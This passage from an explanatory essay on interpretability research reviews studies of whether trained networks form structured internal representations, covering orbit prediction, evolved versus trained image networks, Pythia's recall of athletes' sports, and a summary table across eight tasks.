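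In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions very accurately, then trained it further to report the gravitational force on each planet. The formula that best described its answers wasn't Newton's law, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. This is good evidence against a Newtonian mechanism, though not against every kind of structure, since Kepler could predict the position of Mars from an ellipse without any law of force.

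Also in 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two sets of small networks that draw nearly identical pictures. People had evolved the first set on a website by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, and ordinary training produced the second set to match those images. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. Changing a weight in the trained network usually distorted the picture in ways that matched no part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of internal structure "fractured" and "entangled".

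This is the clearest example of networks with matching outputs but very different internal organization. It is weaker evidence about generalization, because the prediction concerns networks that succeed on new cases, while each trained network here had only one picture to reproduce and saw all of it during training.

### Facts with no steps to find

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain how the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They traced the recall to about 50,000 neurons in five layers but couldn't explain how those neurons do it.

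The researchers came to think that there may be no explanation of the usual kind. An algorithm has meaningful intermediate steps when different inputs share features that help determine the answer, as numbers ending in 6 do in addition. Athletes' names share features, such as the first name George, but these hardly help to predict a sport. The researchers allow that some names do offer clues. They could describe a neuron exactly by listing its response to every athlete, perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, but that list would itself be a lookup table. They also suggest that the neurons might be organized in another way, perhaps as many weak predictions that add up to a reliable answer, but they know of no efficient way to search through such hypotheses.

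This limits how much of a language model the prediction covers, because so many questions ask for facts like these. It doesn't contradict the prediction, which applies only where a model can generalize.

### How often the prediction held

The results for each task are as follows:

| Task | Shared computation | Domain information | Structured representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Yes | Yes | Yes in the networks that researchers have deciphered |
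| Othello | Yes | Yes | Yes, alongside a probable shortcut |
| Hidden processes | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the causal evidence is incomplete |
| Small sums in language models | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Taxi journeys | Yes | Yes | No coherent map |
| Orbits | Yes | Yes | No consistent law of force |
| Drawing one picture | Yes | Yes | Not in the trained networks |
| Athletes' sports | Unclear | Yes | Probably nothing to find |

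All the models had domain information, and shared computation was missing or unclear only in the athlete case, where there is little to share. Structured representation was clearly present in two of the eight cases and to some degree in two more. These proportions aren't a reliable success rate because researchers didn't pick the tasks at random. Some looked for tasks with a structure they could recognize, while others designed tests to expose a lack of structure.

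The small tasks also differ from language in ways that could make similar structure either more or less likely in a language model. The network for modular addition had only one task to learn, had plenty of capacity, and trained on nearly a third of all possible inputs. A language model has to fit thousands of subjects into the same weights. That might lead it to reuse one good representation in many places, or to rely on a rough rule for each subject. We can't tell from the studies of small networks which happens more often.

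Researchers knew what to look for because they could calculate the correct board after every move in Othello and the correct belief state after every symbol of a hidden process, and they trained their probes on those. Even then, they first missed the simplest description of the Othello board, and modular multiplication looked disordered until someone relabelled the numbers. For a question about a family quarrel, nobody can specify the correct internal states in advance, so researchers have no targets for training a probe.
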